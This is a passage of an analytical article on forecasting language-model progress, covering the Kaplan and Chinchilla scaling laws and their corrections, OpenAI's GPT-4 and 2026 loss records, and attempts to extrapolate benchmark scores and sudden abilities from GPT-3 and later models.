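| 10 × the size, 10 × the text | 1.75 trillion | 3 trillion | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.85 |

With 100 times as many parameters but no more training text, GPT-3 would have had about the same loss as Chinchilla, which was trained with less than a fiftieth of the compute that this larger GPT-3 would have needed. Extending the curves of OpenAI's eight models to larger sizes means assuming that GPT-3's successor would be scaled up in this inefficient way.

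DeepMind tested the theory by training Chinchilla. The new results implied that, with the compute used for its earlier model Gopher, DeepMind should have trained a model of only 40 to 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it got a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the test text. This comparison of two finished models trained with equal compute is harder to dispute than the exact value of a fitted exponent.

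The two studies imply very different model sizes for GPT-3's training compute. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas give roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues' results point to about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters, between the two. For a model of that size, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

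It is probably a coincidence that the floor of 1.69 is so close to the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured two years earlier. DeepMind used different text and a different vocabulary, and losses in nats per token are not directly comparable when the tokens differ. For the same reason, the formula's 2.00 for GPT-3 does not conflict with OpenAI's own figure of about 1.73.

### Why the advice was wrong, and what happened to the correction

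Kaplan and colleagues were right that loss falls smoothly with scale. But they misjudged the best model size for each compute budget because their smallest runs looked worse than they should have.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the parameters settle by the end of training. OpenAI's runs mostly used a schedule long enough for about 130 billion tokens. A model measured early in such a run still has a high learning rate and does worse than one whose schedule was set to end at that point. Small models therefore seemed best at small budgets, where large models can be trained only briefly. This effect shrank at larger budgets, which made the best size seem to grow faster with budget than it really did.

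Later work found other causes. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated OpenAI's procedure and corrected it one step at a time until it agreed with DeepMind's. They needed three corrections, and the learning-rate schedule was not among them:

- OpenAI had left out the cost of the network's final layer, which is a large part of a small model's compute.
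- Every run began with a warm-up of 3,000 batches, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than a very small model's entire ideal run.
- The other training settings needed to change with model size.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers for the network, because this gave straighter lines on their plots. The table adds relatively little to a large model's count. But a one-layer network eight numbers wide has 768 parameters without the table, the same count as OpenAI's smallest model, and the table adds about 400,000 more for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study at OpenAI's small scale and with OpenAI's way of counting, they got nearly OpenAI's answer.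 The two explanations overlap, since both concern parts of a network that matter much only when the rest is tiny.

DeepMind's formula needed a correction too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. The published version did not fit the points well and disagreed with DeepMind's other two methods. Its margins of error were also absurdly small. To justify them, DeepMind would have needed over 600,000 training runs, and it had probably used fewer than 500. The new fit was:

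L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For GPT-3 this gives a size term of 0.06, a data term of 0.13 and a total of 2.01. The total has hardly changed, and GPT-3 is still short of data, but there is less room for improvement. GPT-3 is only 0.19 nats above the floor in the corrected formula, compared with 0.31 in the published one. The floor is the part of these formulas that a long-range forecaster would most like to know, but the runs constrain it least because their losses are all well above it. Two fits can give nearly the same losses for existing models and still differ by a third or more in how much improvement remains.

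Because of the mistake about data, anyone who forecast GPT-3's successors by simply extending the 2020 curves would have expected too much from size alone. They would also have missed that developers could get a better model for the same money by training a smaller one for longer.

### GPT-4's loss

Developers can also use a scaling law to predict their own next model's loss. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant, the form that Henighan and colleagues had used, to smaller models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss almost exactly matched the prediction.

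The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or about 243,000 PF-days. If that is roughly right, the largest model in the fit used about 24 PF-days, less than the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. GPT-4's compute was far beyond the crossing at 10^4 PF-days. If the loss had suddenly levelled off there, the small models would not have shown it, and the prediction would have been wrong.

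This is the most impressive result in this line of work, although the evidence for it is one graph. OpenAI published neither the fitted constants nor GPT-4's size, data or compute, so no outsider could repeat the calculation. It also announced the prediction only after it had come true, and a company has less reason to publish a failure. The result also depends on training the small models in the same way as the large one. A law fitted to one method does not predict what a better method will do. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that, between 2019 and 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

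GPT-4 also does not show which of the 2020 predictions came closest, because its published loss is for code. Code is more repetitive than ordinary writing, so its losses cannot be compared with the 1.40, 1.5 or 1.7 nats predicted for web text.

### The loss record of 2026

For more than three years after GPT-4, outsiders had little information about the loss of OpenAI's models. Then, in November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's record of loss since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The post calls loss "log-perplexity". The record is again of loss on OpenAI's own code, and it covers pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any training by reward.

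GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newest models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, plotted the loss of 13 of these models against their release dates. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

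Scaling laws give no reason to expect such a bend. Under a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a fixed percentage, so each year's drop is slightly smaller than the last. Near a floor, the drops shrink even faster. To bend the curve downwards, OpenAI must have increased its compute much more quickly than before, improved its methods, or both. It has not published these models' parameter counts, training tokens or compute, so the public record cannot show how much compute and methods each contributed.

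OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026) gives a similar but less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use properly.

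The earlier part of the record fits this explanation fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. So the slow decline of 0.022 a year is largely an average of one early drop and a long flat stretch. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, reached 0.876, but its successors went back to about 0.90. A chart of loss by release date therefore partly reflects which model sizes OpenAI chose to sell.

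If the bend is mostly delayed progress, the average rate over the whole period predicts future progress better than the rate since February. Over the four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.06 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would take a little over a year to go from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki singled out. It would take about five or six months at the rate since February, and about three years at the rate before 2026.

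The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so GPT-4o may have improved more than its loss suggests. That would make the flat stretch less flat, but it could not explain a fall in 2026 among models that share the new vocabulary. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of code, but doubts that this explains the bend. Microsoft has since run its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same vocabulary and got 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft has therefore also moved well below GPT-4's level, though a single result doesn't show how quickly it got there.

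Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 experiments, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't capture what the model learns later through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

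## Extrapolating test scores from eight models

Loss turned out to be fairly predictable, but forecasting what GPT-3's successors could do required predicting test scores. In 2020, two forum posts tried to do this using the results of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions. *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated each test separately and predicted that about half would gain little from larger models. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) averaged the tests and found a steady improvement that could lead to nearly perfect scores if someone paid for larger models. Both posts used the same data, so their forecasts differed because of how they drew the curves.

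### Sorting the tests by eye

*Predictions for GPT-N* examines the shape of the curve as each score rose with the number of parameters. For a few tests, the author statistically compared a straight line with a more flexible curve. The author judged the rest by eye, and warned that extending a trend seen over three orders of magnitude of size to many more was dangerous.

Scores seemed to be levelling off on ten tests, including HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, WiC and the reading tests RACE and CoQA, as well as on translation. The trend was unclear for another seven. Scores were rising in a straight line on others, including TriviaQA, WebQuestions and the SuperGLUE average, and at an increasing rate on a few, such as arithmetic and word scrambling. The author concluded that about half the skills would probably not improve much as models got larger.

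Readers objected straight away. One pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, CoQA and the reading test ReCoRD were already close to human level or to 100%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every curve must eventually flatten. Another reader thought translation looked flat because of how researchers score it. The usual metric, BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and this reader had seen GPT-3 adapt tone and cultural references in ways that BLEU would not capture.

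Developers later published scores that can be used to check some of these judgements. The table gives GPT-3's scores when the prompt included examples. RACE-h is the high-school half of RACE, and Claude 2 is a model that Anthropic released in 2023.

| Test | Trend seen in 2020 | GPT-3 | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | levelling off | 86.4% | PaLM 89.7% |
| PIQA | levelling off | 82.3% | PaLM 85.2% |
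| HellaSwag | levelling off | 79.3% | PaLM 83.8%, GPT-4 95.3% |
| RACE-h | levelling off | 46.8% | Claude 2 88.3% |
| TriviaQA | straight line | 71.2% | PaLM 81.4% |

Scores on LAMBADA had little room left to rise. PaLM made about a quarter fewer errors than GPT-3, but this raised the score by only 3 points. A flat curve is almost guaranteed on a test like this, so it shows very little about whether the underlying skill is still improving.

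PIQA is a more convincing success for the forecast. GPT-3 still scored more than 10 points below people, and PaLM, with about eight times the training compute, scored only 3 points higher than GPT-3.

HellaSwag looked like another success for a while. A straight line through the scores of the eight GPT-3 models gives about 92% for a model of PaLM's size, and PaLM scored 83.8%. A year later GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about the same as people. The RACE-h forecast was wrong. GPT-3 scored only about a third of the way from random guessing to the best specialised systems of the time, and smaller models scored nearly as well. Within about three years, a general-purpose model had nearly caught up with those systems. The WiC forecast was also wrong, but in a different way, since users got GPT-3 itself to score well above chance with a better prompt.

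The straight lines were no more accurate than the flat ones. Extending the TriviaQA line to PaLM's size gives about 88%, nearly 7 points too high, even though PaLM was also trained on more than twice as much text as GPT-3.

None of these results strictly refutes the curves, which were for models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 used more text and then trained the models further on human judgements. But readers wanted to know what the next models would score, and the shape of a single test's curve predicted that poorly.

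### Finnveden's method

Finnveden started by putting the tests on a common scale. He used the scores with examples in the prompt, subtracted what a model would get by guessing, and divided by the distance between guessing and the best possible score:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Random guessing gets 25% on HellaSwag. If the maximum is 100%, rescaling so that guessing counts as 0% turns GPT-3's 79.3% into 72% and the smallest model's 33.5% into 11%. For many tests he had to estimate the maximum. Where researchers had measured human performance, he set it about 5 points higher, and for translation he guessed a maximum BLEU score of 55.

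Next, Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and common sense, and gave each category equal weight. OpenAI's summary graph gave each test equal weight, and its average score rose noticeably faster at the largest model. Finnveden traced much of this acceleration to arithmetic, which had ten tests while a typical category had four or five. Weighting by category removed most of the acceleration, but it made a single set of word analogies count as much as the eight tests of SuperGLUE. He called weighting by category a better solution, though "hardly ideal".

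His most important choice was to plot the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, reading the losses off a graph by Brown and colleagues. A large model trained on too little text improves less than its size would suggest, both in loss and in test scores. Plotting scores against loss therefore removes some of the flattening that appears when scores are plotted against size, which is one reason he saw steady lines where the other forecaster saw curves levelling off.

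The method relies on the assumption that two models with the same loss will get about the same scores, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden accepted this assumption because he expected deviations on single tests to average out. Later work has mostly supported it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models with equal loss tended to perform equally well, regardless of their size and how much text they were trained on.

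On the new axis, the lines for most categories looked fairly straight and rose at similar rates, which surprised him given how different the tests were. The exceptions were arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI. He concluded that GPT-3 had continued the trend from the smaller models without accelerating it.

### Lines, S-curves and the missing bend

To extrapolate beyond GPT-3, Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He expected scores on any test to start near chance, rise quickly, and then slow as they approached the maximum. A straight line misses the slowdown, so he thought it would be too optimistic above about 90%. An S-curve seemed a more sensible middle guess, but he suspected it would be too pessimistic, because it bends early and the data still looked straight.

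He could not tell from the data where the bend would come. The usual S-curve, the logistic, has three unknowns:

score = A / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of compute (or of loss, with the sign reversed), A is the level at which the curve flattens out, k is its steepness and m is its midpoint. Far to the left of the midpoint, the formula is almost exactly A·e^(−km)·e^(kx). We can estimate k and the product A·e^(−km) from data in that region, but not A and m separately, because a high curve with a late midpoint looks the same there as a lower curve with an earlier midpoint.

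The next table shows two imaginary tests on which scores at first grow tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Orders of magnitude of compute | Curve that flattens at 100% | Curve that flattens at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 91% | 48% |

A forecaster with the first three rows could not choose between these curves unless the measurements were far more accurate than GPT-3's. The problem is similar in the middle of an S-curve, where most of GPT-3's categories seemed to be. The curve there is close to a straight line with slope Ak/4, so a steep curve with a low ceiling is hard to tell from a gentler one with a high ceiling. Telling them apart requires points beyond the bend, which nobody had.

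Finnveden got around this by assuming S-curves that run from 0 to 100% with their midpoint at 50%, which leaves only the steepness and position to fit. That makes the curve easy to draw, but its upper half comes mostly from the assumption. He was open about this, and called his views on which curve would do better "really just speculation".

### From loss to compute and dollars

The next step was to work out how much it would cost to lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law was the obvious choice, but Finnveden knew that it would soon contradict their data law. He therefore used their combined formula for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens until it stops improving:

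L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

Training takes 6ND operations if the model reads each token once, so for any target loss he looked for the N and D with the smallest product. At that minimum, the two terms inside the brackets are always in the same proportion, so the number of tokens has to grow as N^0.74. A model with ten times the parameters then needs about 5.5 times the text and 55 times the compute.

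By this formula, 300 billion tokens was almost exactly right for a model of GPT-3's size. Less than two years later, DeepMind's experiments pointed to 3.7 trillion. Finnveden was therefore right that the smaller models had an unfair advantage in OpenAI's comparison, but like everyone else at the time, he did not see how much more text GPT-3 needed.

He took the price of compute as 2.4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. At that price GPT-3's training would cost about $1.3 million, and $1 billion would buy roughly 760 times as much compute. His main conclusions were:

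- Nearly optimal scores were at least three orders of magnitude of compute away, or about $1 billion. He would be "somewhat surprised" if a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute got there, but another factor of 100 might be enough.
- With the methods of 2020, developers would more likely than not get there after five to six orders of magnitude, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- Better methods, offset by problems such as a shortage of text, might lower this to $10–100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might bring it down to $1–10 billion.

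The last range is more uncertain than it looks because it depends on guesses about text, algorithms and chips, each of which spans about an order of magnitude, or roughly a thousandfold combined. He estimated that the largest public crawl of the web held a little over a trillion tokens, and that books, other web pages and private data could increase the supply of text at least tenfold. He would not have been surprised if algorithms became 10 or 100 times as efficient within five years.

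He also considered the cost of using such a model. OpenAI charged about a cent for 250 tokens from GPT-3. If the price rose in proportion to size, a model somewhat less than 200 times larger would cost a cent per word. Freelance writers charged between 3 and 30 cents a word, so the model would be affordable for good prose but expensive for small routine jobs, at least until hardware and methods improved.

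Finnveden expected a model with nearly optimal scores to be easy to adapt for customer service, booking appointments, finding citations and writing routine code, but he did not think it could automate most of the economy. Because researchers tend to fill benchmarks with questions that current models get wrong, he thought progress on any one benchmark might be only loosely related to progress on useful work. He found it more impressive that one model might do well on almost all the tests from a few examples, because such a model could probably do many other tasks too.

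### PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 on the same graph

Unlike most forecasters, Finnveden later added new models to his graph. In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, which it had trained on 780 billion tokens. Google did not report a comparable loss, so *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) estimates it from the model's size and the amount of training text. Finnveden kept his original S-curves, which were fitted only to the GPT-3 models.

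PaLM's average score was right on the curve. The model did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, about as predicted on common sense and reading comprehension, and worse on factual questions, pronoun puzzles and completing passages. Finnveden put little weight on the average, because his weighting of the categories was arbitrary. He also noted that two years had passed and that Google claimed to have improved its methods. A model built with better methods should have beaten a curve drawn for the old ones, so a result on the curve was slightly disappointing.

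DeepMind had published its Chinchilla results a week earlier, which made the dollar figures out of date. If developers could reach a given loss with less compute, they would also reach a given test score sooner. In the discussion under the PaLM update, one reader overlaid DeepMind's graphs and estimated that 10^25 operations would be enough for what had seemed to need 10^27. Finnveden thought this reduction was too large. His own forecast had already assumed that developers would need to add text faster than the simple compute law implied, so there was less to correct. He could not give a better number at the time because OpenAI and DeepMind had measured loss on different text with different tokens.

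By May 2023 he had found a way to convert the old results to DeepMind's formula, and he added two more models. For PaLM 2 he used figures leaked to CNBC, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Google had published scores with a single example in the prompt, so he redrew the curves to match. PaLM 2 was slightly above or below the average trend, depending on which of two plausible figures for its effective compute he used.

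GPT-4 was a harder test of the method because it used much more compute, about 2 × 10^25 operations according to the Epoch AI estimate he used. But OpenAI's technical report covered only four of the more than twenty benchmarks on his graph. The table gives the raw scores and his comparison. ARC here is the harder set of questions from a multiple-choice school science test, WinoGrande consists of pronoun puzzles, and DROP asks questions about a passage that often require some arithmetic.

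| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 51.5% | 96.3% | above |
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | 95.3% | on it |
| WinoGrande | 77.7% | 87.5% | below |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 | below |

On average, GPT-4 performed on trend. Finnveden described it as perhaps slightly below trend, because he would have expected better algorithms and extra training to raise its scores a little more. Four tests are too few for a more precise conclusion, especially since scores on two of them were close to the ceiling.

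In each of these checks, he looked up how much compute the new model had used and asked whether its scores fitted the extrapolation. The results are good evidence that average scores rise fairly steadily with compute, but they don't test whether he would have known in 2020 when someone would train a model with that much compute.

GPT-4 had about 67 times GPT-3's training compute. On these four tests, GPT-3 was on average half of the way from chance to 100%, and GPT-4 was 86% of the way. He had originally concluded that a hundredfold increase would probably not be enough for nearly optimal scores. GPT-4's increase wasn't enough on WinoGrande and DROP, but it more or less was on ARC and HellaSwag. According to the converted curves for GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered the full set of tests, a 90% average would take about one more order of magnitude of compute, and 95% about three.

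### A straight line to 10^35 parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated their MATH results in March 2021 and got the estimate of about 10^35 parameters for a score of 40%. The calculation is easy to repeat. They had fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on mathematics, with these results:

| Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
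| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 1.5 points while the size grew 15-fold, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to a size of 10^35.

A forecast is extremely sensitive to its inputs when it takes a trend observed over one factor of ten in model size and extends it over 26 more. If the largest model had solved another 25 of the 5,000 test problems, its score would have been 7.4%, and the same calculation would give about 10^28 parameters, ten million times fewer. That change in score is not much larger than the random error in a single score.

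A straight line was also the wrong shape. All four scores were near the bottom of the scale, where an S-curve is almost flat and its later rise can't yet be seen. Hendrycks and colleagues could not use GPT-3 to extend the line, because OpenAI's service did not let them give it the same mathematical training. With only examples in its prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 5.2%.

Their own experiments contained a hint that size was not the main obstacle. After extra training on about 5 million generated exercises and 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, an educational website, the smallest GPT-2 scored about as well as a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not had this training. When they had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write out its steps before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because one mistake led to others. They suggested that writing out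 steps could raise scores once models became more reliable.

In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, passed 50% on the MATH benchmark by writing out its steps and choosing the most common answer from many attempts. Its gains came from better training text and a better way of answering as well as from size, so Hendrycks and colleagues were right, in a broad sense, that the field would need new algorithms. But they overestimated how hard such improvements would be to find. Their paper called for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", although it already contained most of what Minerva needed in some form.

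### Epoch AI's back-test

Results from more model families later allowed researchers to measure how accurate such forecasts usually are. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises work by David Owen, who collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 recent designs, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers.

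Owen's method resembled Finnveden's. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, then converted that loss into the compute an ideally balanced model would need to reach it. Then he fitted an S-curve to the scores. To test the method, he hid the scores of the models with the most compute, fitted the curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

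Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude ahead were wrong by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for predictions further ahead. This is accurate enough to be useful while benchmark scores are rising quickly, but it is less impressive near the maximum score, where 6 points could be most of the remaining possible improvement.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. Owen could predict more than half of them with an error under 10%, clearly better than chance or guessing a task's average. But a minority had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. The method also could not predict a steep rise from models that all scored poorly, which is the same weakness that made the MATH estimate so bad.

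A back-test is easier than a real forecast because Owen already knew the general pattern of the hidden scores and knew that S-curves had become a popular choice. Still, he had several times as many models as the forecasters of 2020, and he reported the tasks on which the method failed. Epoch AI thought earlier studies had found scores unpredictable partly because they looked at too few models.

The same summary gave its own forecast that, if trends continued, models would pass human level on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10^25 operations of ideally balanced compute, with about a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI put human level at 80%. Giving a range of compute with a probability is more useful than giving a date or a single number, because it separates how scores rise with compute from how large budgets will be, and allows for some uncertainty about both the curve and the data.

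### Curves with breaks in them

When Finnveden posted his GPT-4 update, a reader objected that S-curves do not extrapolate accurately and recommended a more flexible formula. It comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They observed that performance on a test often follows one power law for a while and then moves over to another, so that its graph on logarithmic axes consists of several nearly straight pieces with smooth bends between them. Astrophysicists use the same kind of curve. For a single bend, or "break", it is:

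y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the overall height, and c₀ is the slope before the break. At the break, around x = d, the slope changes by c₁, and f controls how suddenly it changes. Without the last bracket, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant, which is the form researchers use for loss.

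Caballero and colleagues proved that three popular, simpler formulas cannot describe a curve that first speeds up and then slows down on ordinary axes. A fourth can, but it cannot describe performance that gets worse before it gets better. They tested these four formulas and their own on held-out results from larger scales. Theirs gave the best predictions on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image tasks.

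The objection to S-curves is good in principle. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so how fast scores improve near chance determines how fast they approach the top. Finnveden replied that the broken law seems to drop this connection, which he found plausible. But he doubted that he could use the broken law, because his data were too noisy to draw a line through the last few points.

The formula has six unknowns with one break, and each further break adds three, so the eight GPT-3 models are barely enough to fit one break and too few to fit two. Caballero and colleagues acknowledged that the formula can fit any smooth curve given enough breaks, so they judged it by its predictions. In most of those tests, however, the smaller models used for fitting already covered the region around the break. A forecaster whose data stop before the break cannot estimate d or c₁, so the broken law does not solve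 the problem Finnveden faced in 2020.

### Predicting benchmark scores since 2025

Researchers still disagree about whether to use loss as an intermediate step in predicting test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* grants that models with equal loss tend to get equal scores, but that doesn't determine how scores change as loss falls. In the best cases, scores plotted against some transformation of loss form a roughly straight line, but in others they don't. Finnveden's curves could therefore be wrong even if his key assumption is correct.

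*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training compute. The usual approach first uses compute to predict something like the probability of the right answer, and then predicts accuracy from that. The paper also extends its formula to models with different numbers of tokens per parameter, which would have mattered for GPT-3 because that ratio differed more than a thousandfold between the largest and smallest models.

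Other researchers look for better predictors than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), from New York University, notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and some get worse, so no one simple formula can describe them all. The researchers trained a neural network on the records of openly released models to extend a task's accuracy curve from the scores so far and the loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen. These errors aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 6 points, because the two studies did not address the same question with the same models.

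Weak models score close to zero on hard tests like MATH, which makes their scores difficult to extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses two quantities that still change when the ordinary score barely does: the chance of at least one correct solution in up to 10,000 attempts, and the probability that a model gives to the reference solution. That probability can grow a millionfold before the model writes a correct answer on its own. The paper fits formulas to models trained with less compute and tests them on the one trained with the most. Hendrycks and colleagues had only the ordinary score, which moved by 1.5 points.

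Another remedy is to combine tests. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats benchmark scores as depending on a few underlying abilities shared across tests, and allows the rate at which ability increases with scale to differ between model families. Finnveden's average of 11 categories was a crude version of the same idea, with weights he chose by hand.

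Most of these methods, like nearly all the forecasts made from GPT-3, produce a single curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises this and proposes a method that gives a range of possible continuations, including curves with breaks. Such a range would have been especially useful for MATH in 2021, because the four scores were compatible with anything from no further improvement to a steep rise just beyond the last point.

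## Sudden gains on particular tasks

Average scores hide sudden gains on individual tasks. GPT-3's best-known sudden gain was in arithmetic. Finnveden had found that arithmetic accounted for much of the apparent acceleration in OpenAI's overall average. OpenAI wrote 2,000 problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. The table shows the addition scores with 50 worked examples in the prompt.

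| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The six smallest models all scored below 1% on three-digit addition. If scores are plotted against the logarithm of model size, a straight line through the smallest and sixth-smallest models predicts 1.5% for GPT-3, which scored 80.4%. The 13-billion-parameter model's score was some sign of the jump, but a line through it and the next smaller model's score still predicts only 38% for GPT-3.

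Two-digit addition was a better guide because accuracy on it jumped one model earlier. Someone who expected harder sums to follow easier ones might have guessed that three-digit addition was next. GPT-3 also got about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right, and by the same reasoning its successor would do much better on those. But the size of the jump depended on the prompt. With one example in the prompt instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73% on two-digit addition.

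### What the jump might have meant

In 2020 these scores were compatible with different expectations about larger models. GPT-3 might have learned a narrow trick late, which would imply little about other skills. It had probably not memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit test problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

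Another explanation was the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens. A token often contains several digits, and similar numbers can split in different places, which makes it harder to learn a rule that works digit by digit. If this explanation is right, a much smaller model with a different vocabulary might be able to add. Google later gave each digit its own token in PaLM. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing where GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, although it had fewer parameters and less training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the digit tokens as one possible reason and better training text as another. Nobody had separated the causes, because the experiments would cost too much.

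Arithmetic could also have been a sign that other skills would appear without warning. GPT-3's results gave this some support, but also showed how hard it would be to predict which ones. When OpenAI inserted random punctuation between the letters of words, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered 27% of the words and GPT-3 recovered 67%. When OpenAI spelled the words backwards, every model scored below 1%.

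### Predictable in general, surprising in particular

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that such surprises are normal. They accepted that loss falls smoothly with scale and that average performance tends to follow. But a specific skill can still appear abruptly, much as one day's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

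A model can suddenly get much better at one task with almost no change in its overall loss, because any one task is a tiny part of what it predicts. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model's loss on those tokens is 3 nats lower, which is a huge improvement. That lowers its overall loss by only 0.00003 nats, too little to see on a graph.

Besides three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU, a little above guessing, while the full model reached 60%. Google's program-writing models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase. The Gopher example is weaker evidence of a sudden gain than it appears, because DeepMind had no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters.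 A steady gain of 19 points for each tenfold increase in size over that range would produce the same two scores.

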